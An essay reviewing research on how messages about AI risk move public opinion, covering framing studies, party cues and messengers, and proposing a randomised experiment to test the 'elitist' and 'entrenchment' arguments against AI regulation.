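Campaigners care less about how high people think the risk is than about whether they will sign something. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned to compare messages about dangers such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation promised results that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately.

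In March 2026 the group published a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms and reported how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Scores appear to be relative to the most effective message, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The results may not apply in the United States, where most of the data-centre protests are about local projects. They are still consistent with an election in which Democratic campaigns spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres and extinction was a smaller theme.

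*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, recommends much the same strategy. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Its sponsors want to mobilise the public, and it relies on surveys and psychological research, so it is more useful as an explanation of why extinction messages might fail than as proof that they do.

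Remote dangers can still move people, though. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that compared several stories about AI. The most compelling was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports. Extinction messages may therefore do badly partly because they describe a threat to everyone rather than to one identifiable person.

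Party strategists, by contrast, test messages to win support for their party. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a report by Blue Rose Research was meant to find the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF, a technology think tank, is hostile to the report and considers it a party messaging document. But ITIF does identify a problem with using such tests as evidence about policy views, since a message about electricity bills can win a vote for a Democrat without changing the voter's opinion of AI regulation.

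### Party cues and messengers

A party cue can change opinions in at least two ways. It may be a shortcut for voters who have not read a 269-page bill on AI and instead judge it by who supports it. Or it may appeal to loyalty, in which case voters would follow the party even after reading the bill.

If party cues are shortcuts, they should matter less to people who know what a policy does or who think about it carefully. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested both predictions. According to *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026), a summary of that work, clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. These results only partly support the shortcut explanation. They also suggest that telling voters whom an AI bill exempts would reduce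 the influence of party cues more than asking them to keep an open mind.

The effect of party cues on opinion varies widely between studies. Ma and Miles (2025) invented an American trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. People were significantly less supportive when their own party opposed the agreement or the other party backed it. But experiments like this often give participants little information besides the party label. Rasmus Skytte used real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views (summarised in PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*).

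Skytte's result is a reason for caution about attributing the trend in Pew's polls to party leaders. In those polls, concern about AI has risen among liberal Democrats and fallen among conservative Republicans. If one news report hardly changes anyone's opinion, party leaders could have caused that trend only through long repetition or by influencing supporters who pay unusually close attention. However, party cues may affect opinion on AI more than on older issues. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policies, and explains it partly by the lack of established party positions. Trump, Vance and Sanders have since supplied some positions on AI.

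Who delivers a message can matter too. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, correcting false information made people see vaccines as less harmful only when the correction came from someone in their own party. If the same is true of AI, a Republican like Doug Fiefia could persuade Republicans better than Amodei could, but this is a guess based on vaccine research.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered for August 21 to November 1, 2026, comes closer to the American dispute. Under the plan, some participants think about their economic identity before dividing a $100 donation among four organisations working on different effects of AI. The experiment could show whether people want different things from AI policy when they think of themselves as workers, but it does not test the effect of an accusation against the people who warn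 about AI.

### The missing test of the "elitist" frame

No published experiment seems to have tested how the public responds to the accusation that AI safety is an elite project, or to the claim that regulation would protect the largest companies. A limited search could easily miss one, and campaigns may have tested both arguments privately. Politicians on both sides have therefore been using these arguments without public evidence that they work.

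A good test would begin with a neutral description of one bill, such as a pause on training above 10²⁶ operations for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Participants would then read one of four texts of equal length, chosen at random:

- an unrelated text, for comparison;
- the elite argument, that a small, wealthy movement invented the danger to gain control of AI;
- the entrenchment argument, that the bill would protect OpenAI and Google from smaller rivals;
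- the populist argument for the bill, that a few billionaires are gambling with everyone's lives.

Researchers would also randomly attribute the text to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or no one. Participants would then say whether they supported the bill, how dangerous they thought AI was, and who they thought would gain from the bill. Asking these questions separately would help show how the elite argument worked. If it lowered support for the bill but didn't change estimates of the danger, it would have discredited the people warning about AI without convincing participants that AI was less dangerous. If it worked only on Republicans, and only when attributed to a Republican senator, the effect would come mostly from the party label.

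To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in support from about 50%, the experiment would need roughly 1,570 people for each text, or about 6,300 in all. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects on Republicans and on Democrats would take about four times as many, or 25,000. Finding no partisan difference in a smaller experiment would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

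Two additions would address weaknesses in most existing studies. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few headlines once, without a reply from the other side, and gave their opinions in the same survey. In an election, voters hear an accusation many times and usually hear someone dispute it. Half the participants should therefore also read the obvious reply, that the bill exempts small companies, to test whether the entrenchment argument still persuades people who know this. The researchers should also ask everyone again two weeks later, since a brief change in opinion would be of little use to Vance or Sanders.
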